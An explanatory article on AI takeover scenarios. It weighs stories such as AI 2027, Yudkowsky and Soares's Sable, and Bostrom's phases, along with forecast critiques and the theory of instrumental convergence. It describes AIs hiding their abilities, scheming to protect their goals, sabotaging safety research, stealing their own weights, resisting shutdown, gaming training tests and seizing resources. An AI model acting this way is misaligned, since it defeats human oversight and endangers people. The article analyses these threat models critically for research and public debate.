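# AI Takeover Scenarios Without a Quantitative Model: Persuasion, Resource-Seeking and Unintended Extinction

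## What a takeover scenario claims and what it rests on

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain enough control over society's key systems that humans can no longer overrule the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, recounts that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised versions of this worry in the early days of computing. Nobody has observed a takeover or has a tested numerical model of one, so the case that it could happen rests mostly on scenarios, which describe sequences of events that would lead to a takeover. Their writers usually offer them to show that a takeover could happen, not that it will.

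Critics ask these writers, "But how?" The question reached the general press in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned over the dangers of the work. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%. In a wire story that Scripps News ran as *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, CNN asked exactly how software would kill 8.3 billion people. According to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*, Coxon conceded that specific scenarios are very hard to convey. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued in the CNN story that scientific claims must be open to disproof, and that this separates them from religious arguments.

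Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they explain why they use a story to answer critics who ask how an AI would take over. Someone who plays chess against the program Stockfish cannot predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish does, but can easily predict that it will win. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of a machine much better than people at steering events in the real world. On this view, nobody can supply the exact method of a takeover, so a story stands in for it.

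The chess example shows that people can be confident of the result without knowing the moves, but it is less clear that this holds for an AI takeover. People trust Stockfish to win because chess programs have beaten strong players for decades, under fixed rules and from equal starting positions. No such record exists for contests between humanity and a machine. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Understanding AI's critical review of the book, adds that battles and elections may be too complex for any intelligence to understand and control perfectly.

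### The recurring terms

*Superintelligence* means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes use a stricter definition, a system "smarter than humanity collectively" (quoted in Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). An AI smarter than any individual might still lose to several billion people with their own institutions and tools.

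*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It requires neither malice nor consciousness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. An *instrumental goal* is something, such as money, computing power or staying switched on, that an agent pursues because it helps with another goal.

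*Loss of control* is a state in which humans cannot correct or stop AI systems, whether or not anyone dies. Writers distinguish an active form, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight, from a passive one, in which people hand over important decisions because they trust the systems or fear falling behind competitors. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) relays a scheme with three degrees of severity: "deviation", in which the harm is small and easy to interrupt; "bounded" loss of control, in which it is severe but people can still interrupt it; and "strict" loss of control, in which it is severe and very hard to interrupt.

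Definitions of takeover also vary. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, counts only cases in which misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, and excludes power that AIs acquire through payment or trade in deals they largely honour. Under that definition, it would not be a takeover if AIs fairly bought nearly everything, even if humans could no longer overrule them.

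*Extinction* is the death of every human. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes it from two other permanent outcomes. In irreversible civilizational collapse, people may survive but cannot preserve or restore a viable civilization. In permanent disempowerment, people may live comfortably but have no realistic way to regain influence over civilization's direction. Public debate blurs these outcomes, so two people can quote the same p(doom), a personal probability of AI catastrophe, for different events. Some mean literal extinction, while others include collapse or loss of control (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

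### Four claims inside one story

In the CNN story that Scripps News carried, Soares gave a compact version of the argument. If escaped AIs have any goal that more computers would serve, and do not care about people, then by default "they just transform the world into a configuration that we cannot survive". That sentence contains at least four claims:

1. *Capability.* AI systems could gain the abilities that a takeover needs.
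2. *Motive.* They would have a reason to use those abilities against human control.
3. *Success.* The attempt would work, despite resistance.
4. *Extinction.* Everyone would die as a result.

A person can accept any of these steps and doubt the next. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that evidence for one step in a pathway does not automatically support the whole pathway.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is one of the more careful attempts to separate the claims. Its argument has six premises about what happens by 2070, each conditional on the ones before it. The first is that people will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. The second is that they will have strong incentives to do so. The third is that it will be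 much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. The fourth is that some deployed systems will seek power in these ways with serious effects, which Carlsmith suggests means more than a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth is that this will grow until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity. The sixth is that this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. None of the premises requires anyone to die, so the argument could be sound even if AI never causes human extinction.

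A capable system also needs the opportunity to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats as a separate condition the deployment environment, which includes what an AI system connects to, through which channels, and with what permissions. For example, a system with access to cloud computing has chances to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks. The motive doesn't have to come from misalignment, since a person could instruct a system to undermine human control.

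Kraus questions whether a takeover would succeed, arguing that intelligence is not the same as power. The AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story gets past a series of barriers, and people could make each one harder to pass, for instance by tightening security at AI companies and biology laboratories. The AI might also face billions of other capable AI agents, some of them on the human side. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to steer those agents well enough to keep them on that side. Much of the dispute about success therefore depends on whether AI systems would be misaligned.

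Killing all humans can cause an AI's takeover to fail. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* considers a scenario in which everyone on Earth drops dead in the same second, and observes that an AI that did this to something like present society would probably doom itself as well. People still run the power stations and chip factories that computers depend on. To outlast humanity, an AI would first need an economy that works without humans, and a scenario that skips this stage is incomplete.

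Even a complete takeover might not cause human extinction. Greenblatt, who takes the danger seriously, guesses that a takeover would lead to literal extinction about 25% of the time, and calls the topic "very speculative". Sienicki and Sienicki explain that extinction needs a separate argument because human populations are scattered and live in very different circumstances. Anyone proposing an extinction scenario therefore has to show why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail.

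### Kinds of informal support

Proponents back these claims with several sorts of reasoning, and each sort has its own weak point.

The most familiar argument for a takeover scenario is an analogy. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees, apparently because humans are more intelligent, so humans should be wary of building something more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith uses this argument but calls it "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. More importantly, chimpanzees did nothing to steer the process that produced humans, while people will control a good deal of the process that produces AI. Comparisons with nuclear weapons can also be made in either direction, and they settle little on their own. Yudkowsky and Soares list ways in which superintelligence would be harder to manage than nuclear weapons,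 and Kraus answers that nuclear weapons descended from lethal explosives, while AI has so far descended mostly from comparatively harmless chat assistants.

The best-known thought experiment about AI takeover, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes an AI that turns the Earth into paperclip factories because someone told it to make as many paperclips as possible. It shows that an AI could cause a catastrophe without being hostile, but it cannot show that a real system would end up with such a single-minded goal.

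An inference from goals to means identifies what would help an agent get whatever it wants. More resources help with almost any goal, and an agent that is switched off cannot pursue its goal, so a capable planner might seek resources and resist shutdown whatever its final goal. *Instrumental convergence* is the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same instrumental ones. The inference applies only to systems that plan in the relevant way, and constraints can change which means are worth pursuing. Sienicki and Sienicki accept the reasoning but add that it does not imply that every capable AI must seek power.

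Extrapolation extends a measured trend, and it is the only one of these methods that begins with data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the length of time AI agents can work on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that pace held for another five years, the figure would grow about 380-fold, and an agent that can now manage an hour's work would manage more than nine working weeks. But the data describe how long agents can work, and concluding that they could overpower governments requires a separate inference.

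Some takeover stories are meant as existence proofs. They describe one path to takeover, and if that path works, takeover is possible. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes such scenarios, suggested in the CNN story that a superintelligent AI could trick a person into building and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, replied that biological parts have to come together in the right order and under the right conditions, and that one misplaced piece makes the whole thing fail. If Xing is right, that path may not work. Soares describes another path, in which the AI uses an automated laboratory instead of a human helper.

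In *Resources for Part II*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that their extinction story "isn't a prediction" and that any particular path quickly becomes improbable as details are added. For example, a story with twenty steps, each 90% likely given the ones before, has about a 12% chance of happening as written. They answer that many paths lead to the same outcome, and *Why did you pick this setup?* describes their plot as one arbitrary route among many. This answer helps against objections to a single detail, but much less against doubts about an assumption all the routes share, such as that the AI is misaligned, because every route fails if that assumption is false.

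In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) take the complaint further. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier and weaker systems, and say that the book offers parables instead. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an existing hostile superintelligence as proof. A commenter on the essay replied that some dangerous behaviours may appear only in very capable systems, so their absence today does not refute the theory. This seems right, but if today's systems would look the same whether or not the theory is true, their behaviour cannot count as evidence for it either.

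### Fields where people can count the harm

These takeover scenarios are qualitative speculation, meaning reasoning about an unobserved future without a model that yields tested probabilities. A quantitative model has explicit variables and estimated parameters, and people can check its outputs against data. Sienicki and Sienicki write the gap between what AI can do and what people can control as G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), but they state that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the equation is shorthand for an idea rather than a quantitative model.

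Drug safety is an example of quantitative risk modelling. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses the case of a new medicine that might damage the liver. Doctors already know what liver damage is, how to detect it with laboratory tests and how it affects the patient. They can use trials and patient records to find out how often it occurs at a given dose. Climate science likewise has defined quantities, such as temperature and sea level, and physical models that connect them. Medicine needed more than a century to develop the shared vocabulary and reporting systems that let researchers combine cases.

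In the simplest model that Carpenter and colleagues borrow from insurance, the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from each event in it. An analyst using this model needs to know how often events happen and how large the losses tend to be. There is no record of AI takeovers from which to estimate either.

Under *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign odds to them. Someone about to draw from an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions is in this position. Carpenter and colleagues argue that frontier AI is a harder case because nobody can complete the list. Standard probability theory requires a full set of outcomes that do not overlap, with probabilities that add up to one. Suppose an analyst names four separate ways AI could cause a catastrophe and gives each a 1% chance. The total is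 4% if those are the only ways, but if there are others that nobody has imagined, it is 4% plus an unknown amount, and studying the four more closely will not reveal how large that amount is. Counting only what has already happened would put the risk of any unprecedented disaster at zero. Carpenter and colleagues call this habit the Lucretius problem, and propose to counter it by having insurers put figures on invented catastrophes.

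Takeover seems to involve two difficulties. People can list the possible endpoints (extinction, collapse, disempowerment, or none of them) but don't know their odds. They also have no complete list of the routes to those endpoints. Yudkowsky and Soares think the endpoint is easier to predict than the route, so they accept gaps in the routes. Xing thinks such gaps are fine in casual conversation or a debate, but argued in the CNN story that anyone who wants to base laws on the argument must establish a chain of physical evidence with measurable consequences.

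## Written takeover stories and what they can show

In the early takeover stories, a single machine secretly invents new technology and then attacks. In later ones, AI companies, governments and millions of AI copies take part, and people hand over much of the power themselves. Five stories have drawn most of the debate, and they differ mainly in which abilities the AI needs.

### Five stories

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* contains the shortest of these stories. An AI with an internet connection learns to design proteins that do specific jobs. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories that make molecules to order, then gets someone to mix the vials that arrive in the post, by payment, blackmail or deception. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine that can take instructions. The AI uses it to build better machines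 until it has nanotechnology, molecular-scale machinery that doesn't depend on human hands. Yudkowsky imagined that this might take about a week once the AI had mastered proteins. The AI needs only one human helper, but it has to be right the first time about a lot of untested chemistry.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is more of a template than a plot. It divides a takeover into four phases:

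1. *Pre-criticality.* Researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve itself a little, but they still do most of the work.
2. *Recursive self-improvement.* The AI becomes better at AI design than its makers and improves itself quickly. Along the way it becomes highly skilled at strategy, persuasion, hacking and research.
3. *Covert preparation.* The AI makes a long-term plan and hides its abilities. It acts cooperative while it gathers money, computers and influence.
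4. *Overt implementation.* The AI is now strong enough to drop the pretence. It might kill people directly, or destroy their habitat with its building projects.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that a takeover doesn't need superintelligence, because AIs about as capable as people could win if there were enough of them. Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. If those copies wanted to disempower humanity, they could earn money, recruit or deceive human allies, and acquire property where nobody could switch them off. From there they could do research, break into computer systems and build weapons. Karnofsky was asking whether the copies could win, and mostly assumed that they would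 want to and would work together.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed story, and follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain month by month. During 2026 the company's AI agents speed up its research. In February 2027 China steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) of OpenBrain's model Agent-2, which tightens the race. Agent-3 takes over the coding in March. By September Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research, has goals of its own, and secretly sabotages the safety research that might expose it. Staff notice warning signs and someone leaks a memo to the press, but a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using the system.

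In this "race" ending, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 wins over officials with excellent advice and skilful lobbying. The United States and China let their AIs run special economic zones full of robot factories. The two countries' AIs, both misaligned, arrange a peace deal that replaces them with a joint successor. In 2030, this successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In a second, "slowdown" ending, the committee reins in Agent-4 and humans keep control.

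Agent-4 never escapes, and Lifland explained why in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The leading companies control most of the advanced chips, so an escaped AI would fall behind the ones that stayed. Someone would also be more likely to notice it as it spread. An AI that stays put can take over the company and then, through its advice, the government.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells the story of Sable, an AI that a company called Galvanic trains and sets to work overnight on hard mathematical problems. While it works, Sable forms a plan to preserve its goals through the next round of training. Galvanic then rents it out to businesses. Copies of Sable secretly cooperate, get the weights out of the company, and pay for computers and human helpers with money they steal or earn. Sable is not yet superintelligent and fears that a rival company's AI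 might overtake it, so it arranges the release of a virus that causes cancer in huge numbers of people. The survivors depend on AI to find treatments and replace lost workers, so they give it more computers and robots. Eventually Sable works out how to make itself much smarter without losing its goals, and humanity dies as Sable's industry consumes the planet.

### The claims inside *AI 2027*

The claims in the race ending of *AI 2027* differ greatly in how well they are supported. "Observed" means something close to the claim had happened by December 2026, "extrapolated" means *AI 2027* extended a measured trend, and "assumed" means it relied on judgement. Some of the evidence comes from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the authors' own mid-2026 review of their predictions.

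| Claim, with its date in the story | Mark | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents speed up coding and AI research (early 2026) | Observed | Estimates of the coding speed-up in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* run from 1.04 times to 4 times |
| The best Chinese models trail the American leader by about six months (mid-2026) | Observed | One capability index puts the gap at about four months |
| China merges its AI projects (from mid-2026) and steals a leading model (February 2027) | Assumed | The authors had seen no sign of the merger by mid-2026 |
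| Models mislead their trainers to get better scores (throughout) | Observed | OpenAI researchers caught a model cheating on its training tests |
| AI does all coding better, faster and more cheaply than the best engineers (March 2027) | Extrapolated | Trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can finish |
| Automated coding leads to superintelligence in nine months (December 2027) | Assumed | The authors estimated each stage by judgement and allow for a pace up to five times slower or faster |
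| A model acquires lasting goals centred on its own growth and influence, and schemes to protect them (September 2027) | Assumed | Lifland recalled giving the specific goals in the story a chance of perhaps 10% or 20% (AXRP) |
| The model makes its successor loyal to itself (late 2027) | Assumed | The authors call this a hard technical problem, which Agent-4 solves |
| Officials see the warning signs and press on because of China (October 2027) | Assumed | The authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises, and wrote an ending for each choice |
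| Robot factories double their output about once a year or faster (2028) | Assumed | Comparison with car factories, which make their own weight in cars in under a year |
| The AIs kill almost everyone (2030) | Assumed | Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50% (AXRP) |

The observed claims in *AI 2027* come early and mostly concern what AI can do, while nearly everything that makes it a takeover story is assumed. The race and slowdown endings share the same story until October 2027, so even if every prediction up to that month came true, a reader would still not know which ending to expect.

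### Whether the writing does the persuading

In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus considers AI 2027 a work of fiction made to look like science, and argues that it relies on narrative technique to persuade. He points to places where its authors change the subject when they should explain something. For example, readers hear about Agent-3 through a presidential briefing when they need to know how anyone could build it. Each agent is more impressive than the last, but Marcus finds no mechanism that would lead from one to the next. He also supposes that the story needs eight unlikely things to happen. Giving each a 5% chance and treating them as independent, he calculates a probability of about 4 in 100 billion that all eight happen.

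Some of this criticism seems right. AI 2027 says that the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote its material to make it engaging, and Lifland thinks this contributed a great deal to its success. A vivid account can make an outcome feel likely without adding any evidence for it. Marcus also has a point about the supporting research, which shows at most that superhuman coding could arrive by 2027, and coding is only one of the things the story needs.

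*AI 2027* describes mechanisms. One is "neuralese", in which a model passes its internal state back to itself instead of writing out its reasoning as text. Researchers at Meta published a version of this in 2024. Another is a cycle in which a model spends extra computing time to find better answers, then trains on them until it can produce them quickly, much as the Go program AlphaGo did. But the paper lacks evidence that these methods would produce anything like Agent-4.

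The 5% figures are also guesses, and the steps are not independent, since an AI that can automate coding is more likely to automate the rest of AI research. Marcus expected systems like the story's first agent to remain at the demonstration stage for years. About a year after *AI 2027* came out, Anthropic staff estimated in an internal survey that AI was speeding up their coding about fourfold. They may well have overestimated the speedup, but they were using the tools daily.

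### Too few actors

Timothy B. Lee made a different complaint in 2024, before *AI 2027* appeared. In his Understanding AI article *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, he argues that stories of AI doom, like films, have fewer characters and simpler plots than real history. A film about the codebreaker Alan Turing shows a team of about six people and a single flash of insight, whereas thousands worked at Bletchley Park and refined their methods over months.

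Lee argues mainly against Bostrom, who thought that an AI might go from modest ability to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days, and that the first to do so could control the world. Lee replies that AI has been helping to build AI for some time without any such jump. In Meta's report on its Llama 3.1 models, Lee counted more than 30 uses of earlier Llama-based models to filter or generate training data. Meanwhile, the human team grew from about 170 credited people for Llama 2 to 736 for Llama 3.1. Lee also doubts that there would be only one superintelligence, because a company makes the most money by running many copies for many customers. A person with a superhuman assistant could then ask it how to stop a rogue one.

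The later stories partly escape this objection. In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up OpenBrain's progress on algorithms by 1.5 times, then 3, 4, 10 and 50 times, so there is no single moment when everything changes, although this all takes less than two years. Karnofsky's story involves hundreds of millions of AIs. Lee replies that Karnofsky's work treats AI systems too much like people with ambitions of their own. Waymo's driving software, for instance, chooses when to go round a parked car but not which customers to pick up. On this view, people can let AI choose short-term tactics and keep the large decisions for themselves. Defenders of Karnofsky's story and *AI 2027* could answer that competition will push companies and armies to hand over the large decisions too.

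The disagreement about numbers depends on whether copies of an AI count as separate actors, and counting the copies can't resolve that. If a million copies of one model serve a million customers faithfully, they check one another. If they share a goal that their makers didn't intend, they are closer to a single organisation with a million staff. Lee assumes the first case and *AI 2027* assumes the second.

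Adding several rival companies would be a more serious change to the plot. Lifland admits that *AI 2027* has one clear leader largely because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the team began writing in early 2024. The race looked closer by publication, but changing this would have meant reworking the whole story. The same group, the AI Futures Project, later published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which two competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain. Lifland is unsure how much safer this would be. Three misaligned AIs might make a deal, depending on how similar their goals were, but a rival's AI that served its makers could help catch a rogue one.

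In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made the related argument that if technology gives the attacker extraordinary powers by 2030, defenders should have them too, so the bioweapon attack is far from certain to succeed. Kokotajlo replied in the discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that in the race ending, nobody ever learns how to make AIs loyal to anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares give much the same answer when critics imagine AIs on the human side.

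### Steps the writers leave out

Another objection is that takeover stories skip the slow, practical work between having an idea and having a working weapon. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from initial design to production at scale, and a modern aircraft carrier takes about ten years to build and fit out. New technologies need raw materials, precise tools, failed prototypes and know-how that people acquire only by doing the work. An AI that invented a lethal microbe would presumably test it before using it. More researchers may also help less than the stories imply. The number of scientific papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, but it isn't clear that science has sped up.

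Defenders of the stories can reply that skill partly replaces trial and error. An expert finishes far sooner than a beginner, and a superintelligence might need far fewer experiments than human scientists do. It would also need this to be true of only one of many powerful technologies. That is possible, but no one has measured how far intelligence can replace experiment, and the answer probably differs from field to field.

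The objection is strongest against Yudkowsky's 2008 story, in which an untested technology has to work within about a week. It applies less to *AI 2027*, whose AIs spend two years on construction with government permission, human labourers and existing factories. *AI 2027* also deliberately avoids relying on superhuman persuasion, and says that its plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist. However, this plot requires many more people to cooperate, over a much longer time, without changing their minds.

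### Why write the story down

*AI 2027* accepts that its story is very unlikely to come true in detail. It compares the exercise to the American military's war games about Taiwan, and invites critics to write a different continuation from the first point where they think the story goes wrong. Someone who thinks AI takeover is absurd in general can then say whether the absurd part is the automated coding, the hidden goals, the committee's vote or the robots. Buterin did roughly this by picking out the bioweapon. Lifland told AXRP that the story drew some good criticism but fewer good alternative scenarios than the team had hoped.

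The authors also tried for some time to write a good ending in which humanity gets many months or years to make its AIs safe, but they couldn't find political steps towards it that seemed realistic to them. The slowdown ending they published gives people only a few months and depends on luck. Their difficulty is evidence about what they find believable, which is weaker than evidence about the world, but a bare argument would not have revealed it. In 2026 the group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a story about what it thinks should happen. Rodriguez and Cox describe its central step as a verified agreement between the United States and China to ban runaway intelligence explosions, which delays superintelligence until 2040.

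The other answer, which Yudkowsky and Soares also give, is that no single path is essential. Lifland regards the bioweapon as just one method that a dominant AI might use. By that point in the story, the AIs run the economy and the armed forces, so removing the bioweapon would not give control back to people. This answer doesn't cover the AIs' hidden goals, because every path depends on them.

Stories also leave out surprising events. Lifland gives the example of a wild event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely development will never include it, yet it has about a two-in-three chance of happening at least once in three years. A story built from the most plausible next steps can therefore have too few surprises to be plausible as a whole. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few such events.

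### The dates and the model behind them

Unusually for a takeover story, *AI 2027* came with numbers. A supporting forecast estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The forecast drew on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The simplest version of the forecast extended the trend in time horizons until it reached the estimated level a superhuman coder would need.

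In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long examination of this forecast, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The most striking finding concerned a curve to which the forecasters had given a probability of roughly 40%. On this curve, the time horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles after 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. titotal worked out the formula this implies. With t in months,

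H(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

After 4.5 months the bracket equals 0.9 and the horizon has doubled to 30 minutes, as it should. But at 45 months the bracket reaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite. The doubling times, 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + …, sum to 45 months, so the curve fits infinitely many doublings into less than four years. This happens whatever the starting horizon. When someone reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

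titotal had other complaints. METR's data had only 11 points, and two different accelerating curves fitted them about equally well. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. In a second version of the forecast, the authors displayed a curve fitted to scores on a test of AI research skill, but their code ignored the fitted result and used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement. The authors had also promoted their work with a graph that the model hadn't produced.

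Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded several of these points, including the one about the graph, and paid titotal a $500 reward. They dropped one of their arguments for accelerating growth. They still defended using judgement where data are missing, and maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They thought a flawed public model was better than a private hunch because other people could find its mistakes, while titotal worried that readers would mistake a rough model for rigorous research and base life decisions on it. Both sides seem to have been right, since the critique was possible only because the code was public, and many readers had taken the graphs at face value. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, a review of the dispute, argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

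One commenter on the critique suggested that the authors' beliefs came from a general view of AI progress, and that they used the model only to check that this view didn't conflict with known trends. If so, the model's errors weaken the story less than they first appear to, but the model also gives it less support.

The year in the title was the authors' single most likely year, but their medians were later. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches top human experts at nearly all cognitive work, had slipped to 2028 by publication. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, although the model's own output was December 2028. The dates stayed in the story partly because changing them would have required extensive rewriting.

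The forecasts have since moved in both directions. A July 2025 note on the *AI 2027* website moved the median for the superhuman coder a year and a half later, and by the time of the AXRP interview Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around 2030. After news articles reported the changes, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to correct what they saw as misunderstandings. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is slightly easier than the superhuman coder, and is reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

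By mid-2026 Kokotajlo and his co-authors had stopped relying on time horizons alone. Their preferred method starts from the coding speed-up that AI provides and assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a mid-2026 speed-up of 2 times, a doubling time of 5 months, and a speed-up of 20 times when the automated coder arrives. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. If the true speed-up in mid-2026 was only 1.2 times, the growth takes about 33 months and the date moves to spring 2029. This method is easier to check than the old curve and much less prone to explode, but its result still depends on a starting value that nobody has measured well.

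*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also grades the story itself, and judges that reality has moved at roughly 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The authors think their section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was mostly accurate and the next, "China Wakes Up", was less so. They had also expected leading AI companies to have better security by then, and their largest error was to overestimate how much the public would care about AI. They calculate that at 75% of the story's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. They graded their own work, but they had published the predictions in advance, and most takeover stories have no comparable record.

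All of these numbers concern how fast AI improves. The team had no comparable model for whether the AIs would turn against people. When asked how the team decided that they would, Lifland said it was probably just the team's median view at the start, and admitted to being generally confused about the chances. Lifland has considered simulating an AI's goals step by step through training, with tests that sometimes catch a problem and sometimes miss it, but doubts that this would be much use without a sound way to estimate how likely the AI is to be misaligned at each step.

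## Why an AI might seek resources: the theoretical argument

The best-known theoretical argument that AIs would have a motive for takeover is instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to seek resources. Researchers have debated this since 2008, using both informal arguments and theorems. Much of the disagreement comes from treating three different claims as one: that resources would be useful to an AI, that it would therefore try to get them, and that it would do so even if the result were disastrous for people.

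### The argument in words

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. The main example in Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, is a robot that only wants to play chess and would therefore resist being switched off. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that the robot could spend money on chess books and tutors. It would also want resources early, so that it could use them for longer and keep rivals from getting them first.

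Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis and paired it with an "orthogonality thesis", according to which more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Put together, the informal argument has roughly five premises:

1. The AI chooses the actions that it expects to serve its goals best.
2. Intelligence doesn't guarantee humane goals. A brilliant planner could want nothing except more digits of pi.
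3. Space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal, given the technology to use them.
4. A capable planner will notice this.
5. Taking the resources costs the AI less, by its own standards, than they are worth to it.

If all five hold, the AI will tend to acquire resources, including ones that people need.

Omohundro supports the first premise with a theorem from economics. A utility function gives every outcome a score, and an agent maximises expected utility if it picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average score. An agent whose choices don't fit this pattern can lose resources and get nothing in return. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could keep paying to travel in circles. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to look for such flaws in itself and remove them. Bostrom is less sure, because an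 agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies gains little by fixing them. The theorem gives an AI some reason to become a maximiser, but it doesn't show that the systems that companies train will start out as maximisers.

The third premise looks weakest for modest goals. Bostrom considers an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it still can't be perfectly certain that it counted correctly, so it could use more resources to check and recheck. Bostrom says this continues only if using the extra resources has no relevant downside for the AI and it has nothing better to do. Each check removes less doubt than the one before, so even a small downside would eventually end the process.

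Bostrom thinks resources would become much easier to acquire as technology improved, especially once self-copying machines could gather material in space. But an AI without such technology may often find that more resources aren't worth the effort, and rivals of similar power complicate the calculation in ways that Bostrom admits nobody fully understands. Present AI systems seem to lack the technology and to have such rivals, so the argument applies mainly to a far more capable AI without an equal.

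### An agent that does not care about one region

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turned the argument into a mathematical model. Its universe consists of separate regions, and people live in one of them. In each region, an agent can take actions that use up or produce resources. The agent scores the final state of each region and follows the plan with the highest total score.

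Suppose the agent can extract resources from the human region in a way that pays for itself, as solar panels eventually repay the energy that went into making them. Let u be the best total the agent could reach in the other regions without those resources, and U a total it could reach there with them. Let Δ be the largest difference that events in the human region could make to its score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that if

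U − u > Δ

then every optimal plan extracts resources from the human region. For an agent that is indifferent to the region, Δ is zero, so any gain elsewhere is enough, however small.

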